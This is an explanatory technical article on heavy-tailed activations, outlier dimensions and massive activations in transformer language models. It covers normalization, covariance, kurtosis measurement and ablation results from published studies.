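# Heavy-tailed activations, outlier dimensions and massive activations in language models

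## Hidden states, normalization and covariance

Heavy-tailed activations are internal values of a neural network that reach extreme sizes more often than values from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance would. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a largest value of 2,622 against a median magnitude of 0.2 in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter transformer from Meta. At most four of roughly 40,000 values stood out like this.

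Extreme values make it harder to store a model's numbers in few bits, which engineers do to make the model cheaper to run, because the extreme and ordinary values have to fit on one scale. They also cause problems for researchers studying what a model represents, who often treat variance as a measure of importance. Variance squares every deviation from the mean, so a handful of values can decide the result.

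### The table of activations

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's first hidden state. Each layer then produces an updated hidden state of the same length. The hidden states at one layer form a table with T rows, one for each token, and d columns, called channels. Channel 1415, for example, is the same coordinate for every token and in every layer. Each cell of the table is an activation. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels, so a ten-token sentence has about 40,000 activations at each layer. Some papers call the channels "feature dimensions" or "features", which is confusing because most interpretability researchers now use "feature" for a direction in the space that the channels span.

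Each layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. A block computes a vector for each token and adds it to that token's hidden state:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(i)(h(i))

The hidden state at any depth is therefore the original lookup vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. This running sum is often called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because of this addition, whatever one layer adds stays in place unless a later layer cancels it. If an early block adds 2,000 to one channel, that 2,000 is still there forty blocks later unless a block in between adds a large negative number to the same channel.

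The feed-forward block treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get a longer vector, typically three or four times as long, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to d channels. Llama models use a variant called SwiGLU, which computes two of these longer vectors and multiplies them entry by entry. Because of that product, the output can grow with the square of the input along certain directions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) works this out in detail.

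Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. An attention block has many heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The score between the current token t and an earlier token s is the dot product of t's query with s's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights:

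weight(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / sum over all u ≤ t of exp(score(t, u))

The head's output for token t is the average of the value vectors under these weights. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the head must distribute all of the weight even if no earlier token is relevant. With four tokens and four equal scores, each token gets a quarter. If the first token's score rises to 5 while the others stay at 0, the first token gets 98% of the weight and the others less than 1% each. A token that receives much of the weight regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. The first token in a text has no predecessors, so its weight on itself is always one.

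### Normalization

Hidden states vary considerably in size, and a transformer rescales them before its blocks use them. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean over channels from each token's vector, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and shift to each channel. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and dropped it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. Their version, RMSNorm, performed about as well on translation and several other tasks, and cut running time by 7% to 64% depending on the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it.

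Without its learned gain, which the next weight matrix can absorb, RMSNorm is

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

The normalization multiplies every entry of h by √d/‖h‖, which keeps the vector's direction and sets its length to √d. Making every entry of h ten times larger would therefore not change the output. Because the output has length √d, none of its entries can exceed √d, which is 64 for LLaMA2-7B.

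Since RMSNorm fixes the total length of its output, one huge entry shrinks the others. In a model with four channels, the hidden state (1, −1, 1, 1) has length 2, which equals √4, so RMSNorm returns it unchanged. If the first entry is 100 instead, the length rises to about 100.01 and the output becomes roughly (2.00, −0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The last three entries of the hidden state haven't changed, but the next block receives them at a fiftieth of their former size.

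After normalization, the remaining channels together have length √d · √(1 − r²), where d is the number of channels and r is the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector. Their share of the full length √d depends only on r, and is 14% at r = 0.99 and 4.5% at r = 0.999. In the LLaMA2-7B example, normalization multiplies the token with the 2,622 activation by at most 64/2,622, or 0.024. An activation of 0.2 at that token shrinks to less than 0.005, in a vector whose entries have a root mean square of 1.

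Restoring the learned gain makes the effect stronger. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, looked at the gains in trained models and found most of them close to 1, while the gain on a channel with persistent outliers fell as low as 0.004. The outlier takes up nearly all of the fixed length, and then the gain shrinks the outlier too, so the vector that reaches the next block is short in every channel. They prove that its root mean square is at most

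g · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

where g is the largest gain in absolute value and ε bounds the outlier channel's gain as a fraction of g. With r = 0.99 and ε = 0.005 the bound is 0.14g. The size of one channel can thus set the volume of all the others at that token.

Where the normalization sits matters as much as its formula. The original transformer used post-norm, which adds a block's output to the hidden state and then normalizes the sum. Most current models use pre-norm:

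post-norm: h ← Norm(h + F(h))
pre-norm: h ← h + F(Norm(h))

Pre-norm models normalize once more just before predicting the next token. Model developers switched to pre-norm to make training more stable. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that a post-norm model depends on a warm-up period in which the learning rate starts very low. On German-to-English translation, a post-norm model scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up.

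Pre-norm is central to the subject of outliers because it normalizes only the copy of the hidden state that goes into a block, not the running sum, so the architecture doesn't limit how large an entry of that sum can become. *Peri-LN* (2025) compares the result to a highway that carries a large block output through the whole model. Some recent designs also normalize each block's output, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) links to hidden states of more regular size.

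### Variance, covariance and principal components

RMSNorm works along a row of the table, one token at a time. Variance works down a column. The variance of a channel is the average, over tokens, of the squared distance between its activation and its mean. The covariance of two channels j and k is the average product of their distances from their means:

C(j, k) = (1/T) · sum over tokens t of (h(t, j) − mean(j)) · (h(t, k) − mean(k))

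Covariance is positive when two channels tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix C contains the covariance of every pair of channels, with each channel's variance on the diagonal.

Suppose a model has two channels, and four tokens have activations (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Both channels have mean zero. Each has variance (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and their covariance is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.

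Principal component analysis finds the directions that best describe this spread. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define its output as new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, and so on. These components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv, and λ is the variance along v. In the four-token example, PC1 is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, with variance 4.5, and the other component is (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.5. The total is 5, the same as the sum of the two channel variances. PC1 accounts for 90% of it because the two channels mostly move together.

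Adding a fifth token with activations (100, 0) raises the first channel's variance to 1,602. The second channel's variance is now 2, and the covariance is 1.6. PC1 now points almost exactly along the first channel and accounts for 99.9% of the variance. The two channels still move together in the first four tokens, but PC1 no longer shows this.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, and traced this to a few huge activations. They call the variance outside PC1 the content variance. The distinction matters for any method scored on how much of the total variance it reproduces, including sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few learned directions at a time.

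By contrast, a channel that is large at every token can strongly affect the input to the blocks while adding little to the covariance matrix, which measures only variation around each channel's mean. If the second channel in the example were 50 units higher at all five tokens, the covariance matrix would not change, because subtracting the mean removes the 50. RMSNorm does not subtract that mean, so the 50 would make up most of the vector's length at the four ordinary tokens and shrink the first channel there.

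### Features and three kinds of extreme value

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. Each direction w, called a feature, stands for a property of the input, and its weight f gives the strength of that property at a given token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of such properties. It describes features as commonly sparse, meaning that each f is nonzero with only a small probability p.

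Superposition means storing more features than there are channels. For example, five features can share a two-dimensional space by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Their directions overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. Superposition still works because sparse features are rarely active at the same time.

A feature need not line up with a single channel. Blocks read from and add to the hidden state through weight matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that computes the same thing. This also works with RMSNorm if it has no separate gain for each channel. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, conclude that a large feature should therefore spread out, with about 1/√d of its size in each channel. For LLaMA2-7B, that is 1/64. Single channels with enormous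 values are a sign that something in training has made the channels special, which is called a privileged basis. Elhage et al. test for this with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are.

Extreme values form several patterns in the table of activations, including outlier dimensions and massive activations. An outlier dimension is a channel, or column of the table, whose values are unusually large at most tokens. Massive activations are individual values that exceed about 100 in magnitude and about 1,000 times the median of their hidden state, and they occur at very few tokens. Both can occur in the same channel. In Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues found that channel 1423 had large values at most tokens, and that both channels 1423 and 1806 exceeded 1,000 at the first token.

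The remaining pattern, a direction that is rarely active, is much harder to see. Suppose a feature has the value 10 at one token in a thousand and 0 everywhere else. Its variance is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.1, a tenth of the variance of a feature that alternates between 1 and −1. It also doesn't stand out in any channel. When the feature is spread over 4,096 channels, a value of 10 changes a typical activation by about 0.16, less than the median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B. The heavy tail shows up only in values measured along the feature's own direction.

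## Kurtosis and what it is measured over

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

kurtosis(x) = mean of (x − m)⁴ / (mean of (x − m)²)², where m is the mean of x

Multiplying every value by ten leaves kurtosis unchanged, because the fourth central moment and the squared variance both grow by a factor of 10,000. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3 at any variance, and a uniform distribution has 1.8. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially, has 6. The minimum is 1, for a variable that takes two values equally often. Many papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, and some of them label it just "kurtosis" in their plots.

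*The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* disputes the common belief that kurtosis measures how peaked a distribution is. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, so values near the mean have little effect on it. A value 0.1 standard deviations from the mean contributes 0.0001 to the average, a value one standard deviation away contributes 1, and a value ten away contributes 10,000.

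### Rows, columns and directions

Papers on language models apply this formula to different sets of numbers from the table of activations, and the results are not comparable.

Kurtosis across the channels of one token is high when a few channels are much larger than the rest at that token, and researchers use it to detect a privileged basis. Kurtosis across tokens for one channel is high when that channel occasionally takes values far from its usual level. Kurtosis along a chosen direction v is computed across tokens, using the dot product of v with each token's hidden state. A high value means that whatever the direction represents is strong at a few tokens and weak at the others.

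To see how much the choice matters, take a layer with 4,096 channels and 1,000 tokens, whose ordinary activations are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and add one pattern at a time:

| Added pattern | Across channels, at one token | Across tokens, in the most affected channel | Across tokens, along the pattern's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel sits near 50 at every token | about 590 at every token | 3 | 3 |
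| One activation of 2,000 at one token | about 4,090 at that token, 3 at the others | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| A feature of strength 10 at one token, spread over all channels | 3 | 3 | about 11 |

The channel with values near 50 is an outlier dimension. Kurtosis across tokens does not detect it, and neither does covariance, because both are computed after subtracting each channel's mean. The rare feature shows up only along its own direction, which a researcher has to know or find first.

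Kurtosis across channels can be equally high whether one channel is large at every token or a different channel is large at each. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore uses excess kurtosis only to measure the size of outliers, and measures their structure with a separate "fixed-dimension ratio".

He, Noci and colleagues (2024) use "kurtosis" for another quantity in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They compute each channel's root mean square s over all tokens, then divide the mean of s⁴ across channels by the square of the mean of s², without subtracting a mean. The result ranges from 1, when all channels are equally large, to the number of channels d, when one channel dominates, and 3 has no special meaning on this scale.

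A column can have high kurtosis without any outlier dimension. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows that the excess kurtosis of a single softmax output can grow in proportion to the number of outputs when the softmax saturates. A saturated softmax puts nearly all its weight on one output at a time. If each of 1,000 outputs receives that weight equally often, each is close to 1 in one case out of 1,000 and close to 0 in the rest, so its kurtosis is about 1,000.

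### Why the benchmark is 3

Elhage and colleagues derive the benchmark for kurtosis across channels by treating a hidden state as a weighted sum of features. If nothing in training favours particular channels, each feature should point in a random direction.

A standard way to generate a random direction in d dimensions is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the list to length 1. When d is large the rescaling factor hardly varies, so the coordinates of a random direction behave like Gaussian samples with variance 1/d. The activation in channel j is the sum of the features' coordinates w(j), each multiplied by the feature's strength f:

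h(j) = f₁w₁(j) + f₂w₂(j) + …

At a given token, the strengths f are fixed numbers, so h(j) is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers and is also Gaussian. Its variance is (f₁² + f₂² + …)/d, which is the same for every channel. The d activations then look like d samples from one Gaussian, so their kurtosis is close to 3.

The argument holds even if only one feature is active, and however a feature's strength varies from token to token. A row can therefore have kurtosis 3 even if the model has many rare, heavy-tailed features.

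Elhage and colleagues computed this kurtosis for many tokens in a model with 200 million parameters and averaged the results. The average was far above 3 in the model's own channels but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations.

A kurtosis clearly above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, because random directions would not produce it. Sampling noise is small, since the measured kurtosis of 4,096 Gaussian numbers is usually within about 0.08 of 3. But a kurtosis of 3 does not show that the basis is unprivileged. If each channel held exactly one feature, the most privileged basis possible, and the strengths at each token followed a Gaussian, the kurtosis would also be 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this case but think it unlikely, because they expect many features to be sparse. If only 1% of the channels were active at a token, with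 Gaussian strengths, the kurtosis would be about 300.

A test that doesn't depend on extreme values can settle some of these cases. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models from six families, leaving out the tokens with extreme hidden states. They matched each channel of one model with the most strongly correlated channel of another, then measured the correlation on different sentences. It averaged 0.27 in the models' own channels and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the models' own channels matched better in all 12 pairs. A rotation chosen to maximize the match did much better than the models' own channels, so most of what the models share does not line up with single channels. These results suggest that the basis is still privileged without the extreme tokens, but only modestly.

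### One dominant entry, before and after rotation

A vector of 4,096 channels with one entry equal to 4,096 and the rest 0 has a mean of 1, so the large entry lies 4,095 above the mean and the others lie 1 below it. The variance is 4,095 and the kurtosis is about 4,094, the highest possible for 4,096 numbers.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, analyse a slightly more realistic version, in which the other entries are Gaussian with variance 1. For a vector of d channels with an outlier of size d, they obtain a kurtosis of about d − 4, or 4,092 for 4,096 channels. If r is the outlier's share of the vector's length, as in the normalization formulas above, the kurtosis is roughly d · r⁴ when this is well above 3. Smaller outliers therefore also have a large effect, and one with half the vector's length gives a kurtosis of about 260.

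Applying a random rotation to the vector with the single entry of 4,096 spreads the outlier over all the channels. The rotated vector's entries are typically about 64 in size, with the largest around 240, and its kurtosis is about 3. Its length is still 4,096. When Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model's weight matrices to match, the loss changed far less than it does between random seeds.

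So kurtosis across channels depends on both the hidden state and the axes used to represent it. It can fall from 4,094 to 3 without any loss of information or change in the hidden state's length.

This result is a safe prediction only if the rotation is random. Kaul and colleagues instead pick a rotation that adds the same amount to every channel. Subtracting the mean then removes the outlier, so the kurtosis of 3 comes from the Gaussian remainder. If the rotation added 64 to half of the channels and −64 to the other half, the kurtosis would be close to 1.

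### Measured values

Kaul and colleagues trained transformers of the GPT-2 and Llama 2 designs and computed kurtosis across channels separately for every layer m and position l:

κ(m, l) = mean over d of (X(m, l, d) − μ(m, l))⁴ / (mean over d of (X(m, l, d) − μ(m, l))²)²

Here X(m, l, d) is the activation in channel d and μ(m, l) is the mean over channels. They then averaged the kurtosis over layers, separately for the first token and for the other tokens. The last column below shows their first-token values divided by the number of channels, which is close to the maximum possible kurtosis.

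| Model | Channels | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M parameters | 512 | 314 | 78 | 61% |
| GPT-2, 130M | 768 | 515 | 142 | 67% |
| GPT-2, 350M | 1,024 | 820 | 162 | 80% |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 2,048 | 1,657 | 352 | 81% |
| Llama 2, 130M | 768 | 435 | 170 | 57% |

Kurtosis rises steeply with model size, but much of the rise occurs because wider models have a higher maximum possible kurtosis. At tokens after the first, kurtosis in the GPT-2 models is between 15% and 18% of that maximum at every size. The largest model has four times as many channels as the smallest and 4.5 times the kurtosis. Comparing raw kurtosis between models of different widths therefore exaggerates how much worse the outliers become.

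In the smallest model, a modified softmax cut first-token kurtosis from 314 to 106 but left kurtosis over the other tokens at about 80, so the two measurements have different causes.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DartQuant*, report much lighter tails. They describe activations as close to a Laplace distribution before rotation and close to a Gaussian after it, which would mean that kurtosis falls from about 6 to about 3. They also found that optimizing rotations for kurtosis was slow, because rotated activations have few outliers left to remove.

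A Laplace distribution can describe only the bulk of the activations. The largest of 4,096 Laplace samples is typically about 13 times the median magnitude, whereas the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B was about 13,000 times the median. Gaussian channels with moderately different variances can together produce a kurtosis of 6, so that value doesn't require any extreme channel.

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, measured the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of each channel across tokens in six architectures. Some of these use linear attention, which replaces the softmax-weighted average over earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary updated at each token. The linear-attention and related recurrent models stayed below 10, while Qwen2.5, a softmax transformer, had spikes above 30, particularly in the projections of its attention blocks.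 These values are not directly comparable with the hundreds in Kaul and colleagues' results, which describe rows of the hidden state.

The contrast is weaker than it looks from the two thresholds, because the figure of 30 refers to spikes and mean kurtosis differed only by a factor of two to three. When Dong and colleagues followed two models through training, the softmax model ended with clearly heavier-tailed weights, but activation kurtosis was similarly volatile in both. They also found high kurtosis within 16-by-16 blocks of values in every architecture, including those with low kurtosis overall.

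Published models also differ in size and training data, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to attention. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, avoided this problem by training 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in the part that mixes information between tokens. The softmax models developed one dominant channel in the hidden state, with nearly the same magnitude at every token. Outliers were weaker in recurrent models with decay, whose running summary fades as new tokens arrive. Decay seems to matter more than the absence of softmax, since linear attention without decay did about as badly as softmax attention in 4-bit arithmetic. Across all the models, the kurtosis of the hidden state closely tracked the damage from quantization.

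### The max-to-median ratio

Some researchers prefer a simpler measure, the largest magnitude in a token's hidden state divided by the median magnitude:

ratio = max over channels of |h(j)| / median over channels of |h(j)|

The ratio of the largest absolute activation to the median absolute activation is between 5 and 6 for 4,096 Gaussian activations. He et al. average this ratio over tokens and report that it correlates strongly with their version of kurtosis.

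Once an outlier dominates, making it larger increases the ratio but barely changes kurtosis. Raising a single activation from 2,000 to 4,000 among 4,096 ordinary ones doubles the ratio but increases kurtosis by less than 0.2%, because kurtosis is already near its maximum. The ratio has no maximum, so it remains useful for comparing very large outliers.

The ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise while the largest activation shrinks, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether a massive activation is growing. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked the ratio at the sink token, which draws much of the attention, while training a model with 51 million parameters. In one layer the ratio climbed steadily to about 400 over 40,000 steps. The largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising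 because the median shrank faster.

Medium-sized channels can also change without affecting the ratio much. In the open model Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio had largely settled by about training step 10,000. But between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the three largest channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. Kurtosis depends on the square of that share, so it would have roughly tripled if the three channels had kept their relative sizes.

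### Dependence on a few samples

Kurtosis estimated from n values cannot exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1). The channel in the earlier example, with activations 2, 1, −1, −2 and 100, has a kurtosis of 3.24, barely above the Gaussian value of 3, because five values cannot give more than 3.25.

The maximum is higher with more data, but a single value can still determine the result. Removing one token from the table's second example lowers the channel's kurtosis from about 1,000 to 3. A sample can just as easily miss rare events. A feature that is active at one token in 100,000 is absent from about 90% of 10,000-token samples, where the kurtosis along its direction would look ordinary.

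Kurtosis across tokens can also depend on sequence length. If a channel has a massive activation at the first token of every text, its kurtosis is about 1,000 when the texts are 1,000 tokens long and about 4,000 when they are 4,000 tokens long, even though the model and the activation are the same. Kaul and colleagues avoid this by reporting the first token separately. De Varda and colleagues dropped the first token, final punctuation and special tokens from their analysis after finding that the extreme size of these hidden states inflated their results.

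## Outlier dimensions: channels that are large at most tokens

Much of the early evidence on outlier dimensions came from BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. In BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters and 768 channels, channels 308 and 381 reach extreme values at up to 95% of tokens. Some papers call such channels "rogue dimensions" because they dominate cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are. Researchers have since found outlier dimensions in many larger models, but their definitions vary, so a channel that counts as an outlier under one definition may not under another.

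### Four definitions

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) look for outliers in the model's parameters. BERT is a post-norm model, so each layer ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned gain and shift for each channel. They call a channel an outlier dimension if, in at least half of the layers, its gain and shift are both at least three standard deviations from the mean across channels. They loosen this rule to two standard deviations for RoBERTa and to a third of the layers for BERT-large.

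In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) add the condition that disabling the channel must reduce accuracy on a test task by at least five times the usual amount. This makes outlier dimensions harmful to remove by definition.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for outlier dimensions in the activations that enter the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrix. They counted a channel as an outlier dimension if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of tokens. They chose 6 because 8-bit arithmetic stopped hurting the model once they handled all values that large separately. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier dimension. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers affected about 75% of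 tokens, far more than the required 6%.

*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) defines an outlier dimension as a channel whose variance is at least five times the average across channels. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a channel whose median magnitude is in the top 1% of all activation magnitudes in its layer, measured over 50,000 texts.

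Two hypothetical channels show how much the results of these tests can differ. Both are in a 24-layer post-norm model whose ordinary channels have gains near 1 (standard deviation 0.05), shifts near 0 (standard deviation 0.1) and Gaussian activations with standard deviation 1. Channel A has a gain of 1.2 and a shift of 3 in every layer. Channel B has an ordinary gain and shift, but in half of the layers, including the last, its value is 8 at one token in five.

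| Test | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and shift three standard deviations out, in half the layers | Passes | Fails |
| Magnitude of 6 in 25% of layers and at 6% of tokens | Fails: reaches 6 at 0.6% of tokens | Passes |
| Median magnitude in the layer's top 1%, here above 2.6 | Passes: median 3 | Fails: median 0.9 |
| Five times the average variance | Fails: 1.4 times | Passes: 11 times |

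Only the median test requires a channel to be large at most tokens. A channel that equals 50 at every token has zero variance, so the variance test would miss it, as would covariance.

Whether a channel counts as an outlier also depends on where it is measured. In pre-norm models, most of the vectors that Dettmers and colleagues examined have already been normalized. The lowest normalization gain that Qiu and colleagues found on an outlier channel was 0.004. In a model with 4,096 channels, a channel with that gain cannot exceed 0.26 in the input to the next block, so it can dominate the hidden state and still fall far below the threshold of 6.

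Different methods sometimes find the same channel. Channel 588 is one of two outlier dimensions that Puccetti and colleagues study in RoBERTa. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) examines only the attention weights and finds that channel 588 stands out in the output matrices of all 12 layers.

### Disabling the channels in BERT-type models

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled channels by setting their gain and shift to zero in every layer. Disabling channels 308 and 381 of BERT-base changed 48 of its 110 million parameters and raised its loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, so the probability it typically gave the correct word fell from about 10% to about 1%. Disabling two random channels raised the loss only to 2.31. Disabling RoBERTa's two outlier dimensions raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85 and made its predictions nonsensical.

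They also fine-tuned BERT-base, which means training it further, on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task and obtained these average scores:

| Task | Full model | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 58.4 |
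| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 56.9 | 47.3 | 33.8 | 15.9 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 89.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 | 35.7 |

Disabling two random channels changed none of these scores by more than 0.5 points. Channel 308 matters more for sentence similarity and channel 381 for grammar, although some of the scores varied widely between runs.

When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both channels before fine-tuning instead of after, no task lost more than 2.9 points. The finished network depends on the two channels, but further training can largely make up for their loss.

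Disabling large parameters does less damage when they are scattered over different channels. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest shifts in BERT-base, regardless of channel, along with the matching gains. This also changed 48 parameters, but the loss rose only to 3.42.

Dettmers and colleagues found a similar dependence in models that predict the next token. Setting the outlier channels, of which there were at most seven, to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600% to 1,000%. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

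These experiments show that the models need the channels, but not what the channels represent. If a channel is near 50 at every token, setting it to zero shifts every hidden state by about 50, and the later layers were trained with that offset present. The damage could be severe even if the channel had the same value for every input. Replacing the channel with its average value would test whether the model needs the channel's variation or only its constant offset, since this removes the variation and keeps the offset.

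### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the activations in BERT-base's outlier channels 308 and 381 correlates with how often each token appears in the pre-training data. They measured this on Wikipedia text, and the correlation was much stronger than for random channels.

Channel 381's correlation with token frequency peaks in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the channel also does the most harm. Channel 308's correlation is strong in the first layers, but the harm from disabling it grows towards the last ones. Token frequency therefore can't be the only reason BERT needs channel 308.

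To test whether frequency causes outlier dimensions, they trained three small BERT models from the same starting parameters:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | After disabling the most damaging outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Half of the occurrences of common tokens replaced with random rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

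The last model supports the frequency account, because flattening the token distribution nearly removed the effect. But this also corrupted the text and produced a worse model, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a worse model may have less performance to lose. The model with fewer separators is harder to explain. The separator is one of the most frequent tokens, yet making it much rarer left the model more dependent on a single channel. Each kind of text had only one training run, so some of these differences could also be due to chance.

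Results from other kinds of data partly support the idea that skewed token frequencies cause outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in transformers trained on proteins or audio, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. They found two in a vision transformer, and disabling both cut its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Images have no common and rare words, so skewed token frequencies can't be the only cause.

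### Frequent-word prediction in the last layer

Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer, where a model turns its hidden state into a prediction. The model multiplies the hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every candidate token t a score, called a logit:

logit(t) = sum over channels j of h(j) · u(t, j)

Here h(j) is the activation in channel j, and u(t, j) is the entry for that channel in t's row. Because the logit is a sum over channels, we can compute the outlier dimensions' contribution separately from that of the other channels.

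They had eight models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Then they set either the outlier dimensions or all the other dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Without them | With only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
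| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Setting the same number of random channels to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

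In the first five models, the outlier dimensions bias predictions towards common words. Without them, the models predict common tokens less often and a wider range of tokens overall. With only the outlier dimensions kept, Pythia-12B predicts "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, and OLMo-2-13B does so for 21,532. Predicting common words is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" together are the right answer 7.5% of the time.

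The outlier dimensions act like a constant term in favour of common words, which the other channels outweigh when the context calls for a rarer word. Macocco and colleagues found that in Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds against a token that gets no such boost by about 150. They add about as much to "the" in passages where the model correctly predicts "States", but the remaining 5,084 channels add more to "States".

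The other three models don't fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the logits roughly cancel out. Removing Stable-12B's outlier dimensions lowers its accuracy by 19 points, but its predictions become less varied, and the dimensions don't favour any particular word. Last-layer outlier dimensions therefore commonly help predict frequent words, but not in every model.

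In checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the number of outlier dimensions rose from 7 at step 2,000 to 22 at step 3,000 and 38 at step 4,000, out of 143,000 training steps. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points at step 4,000, but by 8.7 points at the end of training. Only 11 of the 38 channels from step 4,000 were still outlier dimensions in the finished model, so the mechanism appeared well before the set of outlier channels became stable.

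The model's preference for common words appeared even earlier. At step 500 it already overpredicted words such as "the", "and" and "of", although it had only one outlier dimension and disabling that dimension did not affect accuracy. The model first learned this preference by other means, and outlier dimensions later became responsible for it.

Most of these channels are not outliers in earlier layers, unlike channels such as 308 in BERT-base, so an explanation of one group may not apply to the other.

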